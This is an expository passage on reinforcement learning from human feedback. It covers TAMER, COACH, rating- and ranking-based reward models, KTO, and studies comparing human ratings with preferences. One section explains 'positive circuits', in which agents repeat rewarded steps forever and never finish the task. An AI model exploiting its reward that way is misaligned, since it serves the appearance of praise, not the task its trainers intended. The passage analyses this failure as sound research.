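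The agent can also keep using its model after the trainer leaves. In tests on Tetris and on a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill, TAMER agents taught by lay trainers reached a good policy in far fewer episodes than agents learning alone. Deep TAMER replaces the simple model with a deep network. When the trainers played the game themselves, the trained agent outperformed them, which supports the claim that a person can judge a task without being good at it. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, object that the Deep TAMER results omit the number of marks the trainers gave, which makes its efficiency hard to assess.

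A TAMER agent chooses each action by the immediate mark it predicts. If a person gives +1 only when water runs over the cup, the agent gets no signal to approach the sink. The trainer has to mark the intermediate actions too, and a long instruction has many of them.

A second weakness is that when the trainer's marks change in strength, a reward can make the rewarded action less likely. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, produced this effect reliably on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They trained it with many rapid rewards to stay still when it saw a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. Shown both objects, it correctly stayed still. They gave it one reward for this, and it drove forward. Suppose the rapid rewards had left a prediction of 4 for staying, against 3 for driving. The single +1 is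 3 less than the prediction for staying, and correcting half of that error lowers the prediction to 2.5, below the one for driving.

### A reward to be added up

A designer can instead treat marks as ordinary rewards and train the agent to maximise their discounted sum. The trainer's model of marks, R̂, then takes the place of a programmed reward function, and the value of a state follows the standard rule

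V(s) = max over a of [R̂(s, a) + γV(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. With γ = 0 this reduces to TAMER. With γ near 1, a +1 for turning to the sink also raises the value of every earlier action that leads there, so the trainer no longer has to mark each one.

Because people give more praise than criticism, a robot that treats their marks as reward can earn more by repeating part of a task than by finishing it. Suppose a trainer gives +1 when the robot carries a cup from the table to the sink, −0.5 when it carries the cup back, and +1 when it carries the cup from the sink to the shelf, which ends the run. Finishing the job earns 2 marks in total, while each round trip between the table and the sink earns a net 0.5 and can be repeated forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the endless round trip is worth 2.9 from the table and finishing is worth 1.9, so the robot keeps circling. With γ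 = 0.5, circling is worth 1.0 and finishing is worth 1.5, so the robot finishes.

Knox and Stone named these loops "positive circuits" in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. They tested the problem in a 30-cell maze, where the shortest route to the goal takes 19 steps, and varied only the discount factor. Agents that looked further ahead did worse, and the trainers who succeeded with such agents gave more negative marks than those who failed. Their paper *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* reports that 66.7% of the trainers created at least one positive circuit, which rewarded the agent for never finishing. The journal version, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), gives 86.6% for what appears to be the same experiment.

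Earlier researchers had mostly avoided this by discounting future rewards heavily, apparently without naming the reason. Knox and Stone found that most previous work on human rewards used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas work on programmed rewards usually uses at least 0.9. One system with human rewards used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away was still discounted to about 13% of its value.

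The alternative is to let the agent keep receiving praise after it succeeds. In a follow-up study, Knox and Stone returned the agent to the start of the maze whenever it reached the goal and let it treat the whole session as one continuous run. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so a trainer's general tendency to reward generously does no harm. The researchers recruited 25 people for each of five discount factors. Agents did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, and γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. Knox and Stone describe this as the first successful case of learning from human rewards in which the agent takes long-term reward into account.

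Agents that gave weight to distant rewards also learned more about the task. The researchers tested the agents that had reached the goal five times within 300 steps by starting them from each of ten cells off the usual route. With γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 such agents reached the goal from every cell. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 found another way. Only one of 14 agents got around the obstacle with γ = 0.9, one of 12 with γ = 1, and none with γ below 0.9. The first test is confounded, because agents with different discount factors may have visited the ten cells at different rates during training. Still, the results fit the idea that summed rewards can convey a goal, while TAMER conveys only a set of actions.

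The maze was small enough for the agent to update the value of every cell about 40 times per step. In larger tasks, an agent has to concentrate on states near its own position. When Knox and Stone imposed this limit, agents took 272 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 without it. The likely cause is again generous marking. Unvisited cells start with a value of zero, so the agent values nearby cells where it has received some praise above a distant goal, and stays among them.

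### A comment on the current policy

Under the first three readings, a given action in a given state deserves the same mark throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption by asking workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to walk to a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green cells. After each step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 (a scolding and a mild electric shock) and +50 (praise and treats), with 0 for doing nothing.

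The dog's behaviour was scripted. Trainers first learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples of each. In the first two episodes, a bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest safe path. In the third episode every dog took the roundabout route, so all trainers marked the same first step.

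| Earlier behaviour | Mean mark for the step | Median mark |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24.0 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18.0 |

People who had seen the dog do worse tended to reward the step, and the others tended to punish it. There was a statistically significant difference between the bad group and each of the other two, but not between the alright and good groups. The experiment compared different people at one step of a very simple task, so it does not show whether one trainer's standards change over time, but the results are hard to reconcile with trainers giving each action a fixed mark.

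MacGlashan and colleagues propose that a mark estimates the advantage of the action under the learner's current policy:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy would choose. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose the robot holds the cup and can drop it, leave it on the counter or take it to the sink, with Q values of 0, 1 and 2. If it nearly always drops the cup, V is about 0 and leaving it on the counter has an advantage of about +1. Once it nearly always goes to the sink, V is about 2 and the same action has an advantage of about −1. Praise for good actions also fades as the policy improves. When the robot goes to the sink half the time and drops the cup otherwise, going to the sink has an advantage of 1. When it goes there 90% of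 the time, the advantage is 0.2.

This explains why the marks changed sign in the dog experiment, but it explains their sizes less well. An alright dog had taken the same first step twice before, so its advantage was zero, yet it received the harshest average mark. Its trainers seem to have judged it partly against the shortest path, which does not depend on the dog's past behaviour.

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the mark f where a standard policy-gradient method would put its own estimate of the advantage:

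θ ← θ + α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

θ stands for the policy's parameters, and the last term is the direction in which to change them to make action a more likely. Suppose the robot is equally likely to choose any of the three actions. With a step size of 0.5 and a common form of policy that holds one preference number per action, a +1 for going to the sink raises the probability of that action from 33% to 45%. If the probability is already 90%, the same mark raises it only to 91%. A positive mark always makes the action more likely, however weak it is compared with earlier ones, so COACH does not have the unlearning problem that affected TAMER.

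COACH keeps a fading record of past decisions, called an eligibility trace, so that trainers can reward more than the latest action. In the TurtleBot experiments, the trainer used a game controller to send +1, −1 or +4. The +1 and −1 signals mostly affected the last second of behaviour. The +4 signal used a trace that fades by 0.01% per step, which works out to a reach of minutes. The robot learned five behaviours from noisy camera images in under two minutes each. Two of these combined simpler skills. For one, the trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave a +4 for the whole sequence. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but neither of the combined ones. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how both algorithms worked.

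Arumugam and colleagues extended COACH to deep networks and trained agents in the game Minecraft directly from screen images, with 10 to 15 minutes of human interaction. They note that trainers praise a behaviour less as it becomes routine, which is what we would expect if praise reflects an advantage rather than a fixed reward. The drawback of this approach is that it produces no reward model to score further experience in the trainer's place.

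Whether COACH converges depends on the kind of feedback the trainer gives. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed it under three kinds: the immediate reward of an action, a 1 or 0 for whether the action matches the trainer's intended policy, and the advantage. They found that COACH ignores the discount factor γ and behaves as if it were 1. In their example, going right earns 10 at once, while going left earns 4 and then 10 more one step later. An agent should go left only if γ is above 0.6, so that 4 + 10γ is greater than 10, but a COACH agent that receives these rewards as feedback goes left whatever the value of γ. They found the same fault with 1-or-0 feedback. The abstract also lists COACH as possibly suboptimal under advantage feedback, but in the section on that case they accept the original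 argument that it should converge.

Their corrected version, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ, and they prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback. The proof for 1-or-0 feedback assumes that the best possible return is a 1 at every step forever. If marks stop when the agent reaches the goal, positive circuits reappear even with a trainer who never makes a mistake. In Knox and Stone's 19-step maze with γ = 0.99, walking straight to the goal would earn 17.4, while alternating forever between a right step and a wrong one would earn 50.3.

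Shah and colleagues also ran simulations in a 10-by-10 grid, with a program supplying the feedback. E-COACH and Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did badly when the marks were immediate rewards and had difficulty with advantages. The researchers cite behavioural evidence that people don't typically give immediate rewards, so TAMER's failure with them may matter less in practice.

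### Ratings of whole segments

A trainer who rates recorded clips avoids the problem of reaction time, and the system can keep the ratings to train a reward model. The most direct method trains the model to predict the rating, with the squared-error loss that Christiano and colleagues used for true scores:

loss = (R(A) − rating)²

If the judge gives clip A a 6 and the model predicts 4, the squared-error loss is 4. Unlike a choice between two clips, a score fixes the zero point of the reward, because adding a constant at every step would change the loss. But the method also assumes that going from 1 to 3 is the same improvement as going from 7 to 9, which few raters would guarantee.

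Rating classes ask less of the numbers. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also tests ratings against preferences, White and colleagues divide the range of predicted returns, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, into one band per class. The model computes the probability that a clip with predicted return G belongs to class i, whose band runs from Bᵢ to Bᵢ₊₁:

Q(i) = exp[−k(G − Bᵢ)(G − Bᵢ₊₁)] / (the sum of the same expression over all classes)

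The product in the exponent is negative only for the class whose band contains G, so that class gets the highest probability. The constant k sets how sharp the boundaries are, and the loss is −ln Q for the class the judge chose. Suppose there are three equal bands for "bad", "neutral" and "good", k is 30, and the judge calls a run neutral. A predicted return of 0.5 gives "neutral" a probability of 0.93 and a loss of 0.07. A predicted return of 0.6 is still inside the band, but the probability falls to 0.79 and the loss rises to 0.24. Training therefore pulls the predicted return of every neutral run towards 0.5, even when the run was almost good.

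Neither loss accounts for a rater whose scale changes over time. On the first day, a judge may give the cup robot a 7 just for reaching the sink. A week later, when the robot rinses most cups, the same judge may give a 3 for only reaching the sink and a 5 for rinsing the cup but missing the shelf. The squared-error model then values both behaviours at 5, because 5 is the average of 7 and 3. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards like this, but had not tested it. The dog experiment supports their suspicion. Weighting recent ratings more heavily helps a model follow the shift, but makes less use of older labels that someone was paid to produce.

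Differences between raters cause similar trouble. If a strict rater sees mostly good runs and a lenient one sees mostly bad runs, their scores may look the same. A designer can subtract each rater's average from that rater's scores and divide by the spread of those scores, but this is only fair if all raters saw runs of similar quality.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, keep the ratings but use only their order. Their method, R4, draws one clip from each rating class, predicts the return of each, ranks the predictions from 0 upwards, and compares these ranks with the ratings:

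loss = (1/n) × the sum over the n clips of (predicted rank − rating)²

If the judge rates three runs 1, 2 and 0, and the model's predictions rank them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. Exact ranks jump between whole numbers, so they provide no useful gradient for training. R4 therefore uses "soft" ranks, which change smoothly. For instance, predicted returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 get soft ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

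R4 needs no band boundaries and lets two runs in the same class have quite different returns. Raters can also add or merge classes during training. For example, a rater can use several grades of bad early on and later combine them into one. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the reward functions with the lowest loss are exactly those that put every run in a higher class above every run in a lower one. The main assumption is that the rater sorts runs by a fixed internal reward and makes no errors, which rules out drift and disagreement.

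R4 also loses much of what distinguishes a rating from a comparison, because it collects ratings but trains only on the order they imply. If a judge rates every run "bad", all the runs fall into one class, so there is nothing to rank and the model learns nothing from the ratings. Adding a constant to the reward at every step also doesn't change the ranking of equal-length clips, just as it doesn't change choices between them.

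R4 learned significantly faster than rating-based reinforcement learning and three preference-based methods on three of six robot tasks, and reached higher final returns on four, in tests with simulated ratings. Each method got the same number of labels, which favours the preference methods in viewing time because each comparison requires two clips. The ratings came from the true reward, so they had none of the inconsistency of human ratings.

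In the study with people, eight participants each gave 100 ratings on one or both of two simulated tasks, Reacher (an arm that reaches for a target) and Hopper. They chose how many rating classes to use, and some used 4 while others used 12. Several classes contained a single clip, and people often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. R4 still learned faster and reached higher returns than rating-based reinforcement learning on both tasks, and came close to its own results with simulated ratings. Participants' average score on a standard workload questionnaire was 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

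The researchers trained a separate reward model for each participant, so they never had to reconcile the wide differences between raters in a single model. All participants rated a fixed collection of clips, so none of them had reason to raise their standards as they watched an agent improve. The low workload score shows that rating these clips was easy, but not that it was easier than choosing between them, because nobody in the study made comparisons. Even so, the study used outside participants, which much of the field does not. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of preference-based reinforcement learning from 2012 to 2024 in which fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested on people other than their authors.

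### Good and bad labels on a language model's answers

Chatbot users often mark a single answer with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, which leaves no pair for the Bradley–Terry model to use. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) in *Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* (2024). KTO trains a language model directly on such labels, as DPO does on choices between two answers.

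KTO starts from a frozen copy of the language model, the reference model. For a prompt x and an answer y, it defines an implied reward

r = ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

which is positive if the model in training has become more likely to give this answer than the reference model is. It then compares r with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the model has moved from the reference model overall. With equal weight on both kinds of label, the loss is

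1 − σ(β(r − z)) for a good answer

1 − σ(β(z − r)) for a bad answer

where σ is the logistic function and β sets how sharply the loss responds. If r is 2, z is 1 and β is 1, a good label gives a loss of 0.27 and a bad label gives 0.73. Training raises the probability of the answer in the first case and lowers it in the second.

KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. KTO has separate weights for good and bad labels, which a designer can use to express this aversion to losses or to compensate for having many more labels of one kind. Its reference point makes it somewhat like COACH, because an answer's implied reward counts only relative to the current model. But KTO treats the label itself as fixed, so a thumbs up that a user gave to last year's weaker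 model still counts in full.

The logistic function flattens out at both ends, so an answer whose implied reward is already far from the reference point has almost no effect on training. This protects the model from some wrong labels, such as a thumbs down on an answer with a high implied reward, but it can also prevent the model from learning from correct labels on difficult cases. For this reason, Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better when preference data is clean and consistent, and KTO when it is noisy.

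In their experiments, on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or outperformed DPO. But most of the labels came from splitting preference pairs and marking the chosen answer good and the rejected one bad. A rejected answer may be acceptable, since the person who rejected it was comparing it with another answer. The result shows that the algorithm does not need paired answers, but it is weaker evidence of how well the algorithm learns from marks that people give to single answers.

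Later comparisons have been less favourable to KTO. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) tuned several methods on four combinations of model and training data, and KTO scored below DPO in all four on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to general instructions. The comparison also used split pairs, and the preferences in them came from models rather than people.

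## Which form of feedback teaches a reward model more per hour of human time

The tests of KTO don't show whether rating or comparing is a better use of people's time. That depends on how many labels a person gives in an hour, how much the reward model can learn from each label, and how often the labels are wrong.

Ratings should yield more labels per hour, since the judge watches one run per label instead of two. A rating also shows whether a run was any good, which a preference between two failed runs does not. White and colleagues argue that preferences alone therefore give no measure of how close the agent has come to what the user wants. A rating on a ten-point scale can also carry up to 3.3 bits of information, compared with at most one bit for a choice between two runs.

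Judges don't need their own rating scale to compare runs, so it matters less if they differ in strictness or grow stricter over time. Comparisons can also separate runs that would get the same rating, which matters most when many good runs may share the highest one. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) report in *The Benefits of Diversity* that most published findings favour comparisons, and they know of only one paper that argues the opposite.

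Comparing two runs directly can be more accurate than scoring each one and checking which score is higher. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), a separate group from the one that analysed COACH, explain that people may compare in a way that produces fewer errors than scoring does. Scores are only guaranteed to contain at least as much information as a comparison if people compare two things by privately scoring each and then comparing the scores.

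### How noise decides the matter

Suppose two runs of the cup robot deserve a 6 and a 5. A judge who scores a run reports its true value plus a random error. A judge who compares the runs perceives their difference, also with a random error, and reports only which run seems better. If the errors are normally distributed, the comparisons follow the Thurstone model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry.

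If the error in a comparison has a standard deviation of 1 and the true difference is also 1, the judge picks the better run 84% of the time. The next table shows how accurately scores rank the same pair. The standard deviation of the error in the difference between two scores is √2 times that of one score, because both scores contribute error.

| Standard deviation of the error in a score | Chance that one score for each run gives the right order | Scores needed to do as well as one comparison |
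|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 2, which do better |
| 1 | 76% | 4 |
| 2 | 64% | 16 |

With an error of 2, the judge would need to score each run eight times, with independent errors, to be as reliable as a single comparison. With an error of 0.5, one score per run is more reliable than the comparison.

Looking at a single pair understates the value of scores, because each score can be reused in other comparisons. A judge who scores ten runs has to watch only those ten, and the scores imply an order for all 45 pairs, while ten comparisons require watching twenty runs. But the example also assumes that errors cancel out when scoring is repeated. If a lenient judge scores one run and a strict judge scores the other, repeating the scores won't remove the difference between the judges.

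Shah and colleagues extended the argument to any number of items. With d items and n scores spread evenly over them, the best achievable average squared error per item is

error = d × σ² / n

where σ is the standard deviation of the error in a score. For comparisons, the error also grows in proportion to d and shrinks in proportion to n, but σ is then the noise in a comparison, and there is an extra factor that depends on how far apart the items are. Collecting more labels therefore helps both methods equally, and the better method is the one with sufficiently low noise. Unfortunately, the theorem only gives limits for the extra factor, and even in the best case the upper limit is 400,000 times the lower one. It proves that comparisons win when they are precise enough, but it can't say how precise that is for a given project. The researchers' practical advice is to collect a few labels of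 each kind on items with known answers, measure the noise, and then choose.

The choice of pairs also affects how much comparisons teach. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a later paper from the same line of work, shows that comparing every item with one common reference item is as good as comparing all pairs, up to a constant factor. In both cases the total squared error grows with d²/n. If judges compare each item only with its neighbours in a chain, the error grows at least as fast as d³/n. The same problem arises when a single comparison joins two groups of items. Ratings avoid it when their scale is stable, because every rating refers to that same scale.

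### Measuring the noise in people

Shah and colleagues then measured how noisy people's answers are. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 100 workers per task, and randomly assigned each worker to either score the items or compare them in pairs. They converted the scores into comparisons and counted how often each method gave the wrong order. Two tasks, taglines and search results, had no correct answers, so their figures show how often workers disagreed with one another.

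| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimating the areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
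| Judging the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring in all seven tasks, so the argument that scoring can't do worse fails in practice. The advantage ranged from 2 percentage points for taglines to 29 for distances. Rating taglines, where the gap was smallest, is fairly close to judging an agent, since originality, clarity and relevance are matters of opinion. In most of the other tasks, people had to give a number they rarely have to produce, such as the frequency of a piano note.

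The times cover the whole task, so the time per answer depends on how many answers each worker gave. If each item appeared in only one pair, workers who compared items gave half as many answers as those who scored them. On that assumption, guessing ages took 6.2 seconds per comparison and 7.0 seconds per score, while judging taglines took about 50 seconds per comparison and 34 seconds per score. The items were also quick to take in, except for the paragraphs of text. Comparing two video clips takes at least as long as playing both, unless the judge watches them at the same time.

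### People judging robot clips

The human study by White and colleagues is the most direct test of learning per hour because it fixed the time instead of the number of labels. Twenty people without expertise in the tasks each worked with one simulated robot. Seven had Cheetah, which had to run to the right as fast as possible, seven had Swimmer, and six had Hopper, which had to do a backflip. Everyone trained one agent with ratings and another with preferences, in random order, for 30 minutes each with a 10-minute break between them. The clips they judged lasted one to two seconds. Ratings had only two classes, good and bad, and the preference system followed the 2017 design of Christiano and colleagues. Afterwards, both agents continued training without human input until they reached 4 million time steps.

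Participants gave an average of 14.03 ratings or 8.7 preferences a minute, which is 4.3 seconds per rating and 6.9 seconds per preference. Over half an hour, this comes to about 420 ratings or 260 preferences. Each preference covers two clips but took less than twice as long as a rating overall, so people who compared clips got through more of them, 17.4 a minute against 14.03. On Cheetah, however, a preference took more than twice as long as a rating, which the researchers attribute mainly to pairs of very similar clips.

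At these speeds, the 16 scores in the earlier example with a large scoring error would take 68 seconds, and the comparison that matches them would take 7 seconds. With the small error, the two scores would take 8.6 seconds and be right 92% of the time, against 84% for one comparison. The speed of scoring therefore can't make up for very noisy scores, but it helps when people score fairly consistently.

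The agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on preferences, or better. On Cheetah the average results were similar, partly because one agent trained on ratings failed almost completely. The researchers suggest that some participants may not have understood this task. Among the three best participants on each task, ratings led to faster learning and better results, but this is weak evidence because the participants were selected by their results. One of the researchers, acting as an expert, did better with ratings on both Cheetah and Swimmer, in a single run for each method. On Hopper, both methods produced a backflip, and the researchers judged the best one from ratings closer to what they wanted.

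In questionnaires, participants found comparing more demanding and difficult than rating. They also felt more insecure and discouraged when comparing, and more successful when rating. But they were evenly split on which method they preferred. One participant preferred comparing because it was more challenging.

These results support ratings for short clips of simple movements. Each rating carried at most one bit, the same as a choice between two clips, so the ratings did not benefit from a finer scale. In a separate test on Cheetah, the expert tried two to eight classes, with three runs for each number, and three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. The participants' ratings may therefore have worked better with a few more classes. However, seven people per task is too few to establish a small difference in either direction, and the agents' behaviour was simple enough to judge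 in seconds.

If nearly all clips at some stage are bad, nearly all the two-class labels will be the same. White and colleagues warn that this imbalance can harm reward learning, and that raters may become inconsistent as they tire. They suggest using ratings first, to learn quickly which behaviour is broadly good, and preferences later, to separate clips of similar quality.

### What simulated judges can show

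Most direct comparisons use programs as judges, which makes large experiments easier to run but means they don't measure human time. The 2017 test with true scores also used programs as judges and had no consistent winner. White and colleagues ran simulated experiments too, giving each method 1,000 labels on a walking robot and 2,000 on a four-legged one. Ratings with five or six classes beat preferences on the walking robot. On the four-legged robot, ratings with two or three classes beat preferences, and adding more classes made the results worse. The researchers suspect that the simulated rater's evenly spaced class boundaries were a poor choice for this robot. Tests of R4 in 2026 also favoured ratings over preferences at equal numbers of simulated labels.

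*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, by Yannick Metz and co-authors (2025), is a broader study, with six kinds of feedback in ten environments. Six environments have simulated robots that walk, run or swim, one has a robot arm that sweeps an object into a hole, and three are driving tasks. Simulated judges gave ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. Here, a description is a score for a group of similar situations and actions.

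The researchers trained expert agents and saved copies at 20 stages of training, then cut clips of up to 50 steps from their behaviour. To rate the clips, they divided the range of returns into ten equal bands. To compare clips, they preferred the one with the higher return and left out pairs with nearly equal returns. Each reward model learned from a dataset based on 10,000 clips or 10,000 groups of situations, and stayed fixed while a new agent trained with it. The researchers repeated this with five datasets.

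No kind of feedback performed best in every environment. Other kinds matched or beat comparisons across the environments, and the two kinds of description generally gave the best results. In three environments, some agents trained on error-free feedback matched the experts, but on Swimmer and the four-legged Ant they fell well short of agents trained on the true reward. The researchers conclude that comparative feedback does not deserve its reputation as the best kind.

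That conclusion is fair for what a network can learn from correct labels, but it is weak evidence about people. A program can calculate the exact average reward for a group of situations, while a person would find it hard even to see what the situations have in common. Leaving out nearly equal pairs also removed the comparisons that take people longest.

The researchers also added errors to the simulated feedback. As the noise increased, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons became much less like the true reward, while those learned from descriptions were more stable. However, they chose noise of a similar size for each kind of feedback. According to the statistical argument, the choice between scoring and comparing depends on how much noisier people are at one than at the other. The simulation can't measure that difference because the researchers set it in advance.

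The learned reward's similarity to the true reward also poorly predicted how well an agent would perform. On Ant, the learned reward followed the true one closely, but the agent did badly. On Humanoid, agents performed nearly as well as the expert with rewards that were much less similar to the true one. Testing the reward model alone may therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong kind of feedback.

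Combining all the feedback by averaging the six reward models matched the best single kind of feedback on one running robot, HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, it did no better than the average agent trained on a single kind.

### Paying for a mixture

Fageot and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed budget between ratings and comparisons. Their model, SCoRa (Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings), learns one set of scores from both. It treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score marks the border between good and bad. The model learns this score too, which puts ratings and comparisons on the same scale.

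They tested it on 100 items with known scores and simulated judges. When a rating and a comparison cost the same, it hardly mattered how they spent the budget. Ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even split all recovered the scores about equally well, with a slight advantage for comparisons. The mixture only became clearly better after they changed several conditions:

- A comparison cost three or eight times as much as a rating.
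- Errors on the best items counted far more than errors on the worst.
- A few items had scores far above or below the rest.
- The system collected ratings first and then used them to choose comparisons, mostly between items that seemed good.

Under these conditions, quick ratings identify the promising items and slower comparisons rank them. In the most striking result, accuracy, on a measure where 1 is perfect, rose from about 0.6 with either kind of feedback alone to over 0.9 with a mixture. The exact mixture made little difference as long as each kind received at least 10% of the budget.

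That experiment had a budget of 100,000 units, of which each rating used one and each comparison eight. An even split gives 6,250 comparisons and 50,000 ratings, or 500 ratings for each of the 100 items. Fageot and colleagues acknowledge that it seems unrealistic to get several independent ratings of the same item from the same person. The assumed ratio of eight to one is also far higher than in the robot study, where a preference took only about 1.6 times as long as a rating. The system used ratings to choose which items to compare and had to pick pairs at random when it had only comparisons, so part of the mixture's advantage may come from better pairs.

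The researchers also suggest, but have not tested, that people judging long videos or texts spend most of their time watching or reading. Rating the material afterwards takes little extra time, and so does comparing it with something they have already seen. On this view, counting labels per hour is misleading for long material, because a judge who has just watched two long runs can score both and say which is better in a few more seconds.

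### Both labels on the same chatbot answers

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds of label in this way for language models. Annotators hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read a prompt and two answers, then rated each answer on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Next, they chose one of six levels of preference, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", and explained their choice in writing. They could not declare a tie but could reject both answers as too bad to compare.

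At least three people labelled most pairs. The researchers combined the three most similar preferences for each pair, discarded 10% of the tasks because even those preferences differed too much, and left out another 22% because the preferences averaged zero. This left 7,118 pairs. The cleaning raised agreement on preferences from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement, but it did so by discarding a lot of paid work. Agreement on the cleaned helpfulness ratings was 0.79.

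The two kinds of label largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Helpfulness ratings alone would miss these preferences, as advocates of comparisons warn.

The researchers then trained reward models on each kind of label, starting each from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model must score the better of two answers higher.

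| Training signal | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7 |

For the weighted version, the researchers multiplied the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". If the model scores two answers 2.0 and 1.0 and the annotator prefers the first, the ordinary loss is 0.31. If the annotator called it much better, the weighted loss is 0.94, so the pair has three times the effect on training. They also tried requiring a larger gap between the scores for stronger preferences, but when they trained on preferences alone, this did no better than ignoring strength.

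Ratings clearly beat plain choices here, but most of the difference disappeared when the labels also recorded how strong each preference was. The remaining gap of 0.3 points equals about nine tasks if all tasks count equally. Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of the label matters little as long as training uses all the information in it. Using ratings first and then preferences gave a further small gain. White and colleagues had proposed the same order for robots.

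The written explanations were not worth the time they took. A reward model trained to write an explanation before choosing an answer scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for one trained to give only the choice. The researchers caution that their explanations were free-form and their dataset was small, so more structured explanations might do better.

Training on ratings also made the reward model's scores easier to interpret. The model mostly scored answers between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every answer below 2. The best model trained on preferences gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which are meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

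This is the best-matched comparison for language models, with the same prompts, answers and pool of annotators. However, it does not separate rating from comparing, because annotators rated each answer with the other in view and compared the two just afterwards. Seeing both answers may have made their ratings more consistent, and the ratings they had just given may have influenced their preferences.

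### When ratings and choices disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected the two kinds of label independently and found far less agreement. The researchers asked people to rate answers from a small language model on a scale from 1 to 7, and separately asked for choices between pairs of the same answers, with ties allowed. They then converted the ratings into choices and compared these with the direct choices on 500 pairs. The table shows the share of all pairs in each combination.

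| | Direct choice: tie | Direct choice: first answer | Direct choice: second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings imply a tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings favour the first answer | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings favour the second answer | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two methods agreed on only 40.6% of pairs, compared with about 33% expected from unrelated answers with the same totals. When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged 42,000 pairs, it agreed with itself on 42%.

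The two methods disagreed on nearly 60% of pairs, but in about three-quarters of those cases one method gave a tie and the other did not. They favoured opposite answers in 14.2% of all pairs, which is about a third of the pairs where both favoured one. People also disagreed a good deal within each method. A fourth annotator's choice matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. Much of the conflict between ratings and choices is therefore ordinary noise. The conflict was greatest for answers that people considered similar in quality.

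Some of the disagreement between the two methods seems to come from people applying different criteria. In one example, annotators who compared two answers preferred the second because it was dense and the first seemed dull. Those who rated the answers separately marked the second down for being dense and for not following the instructions. If this is common, collecting more labels won't make the two methods agree, because they measure partly different things.

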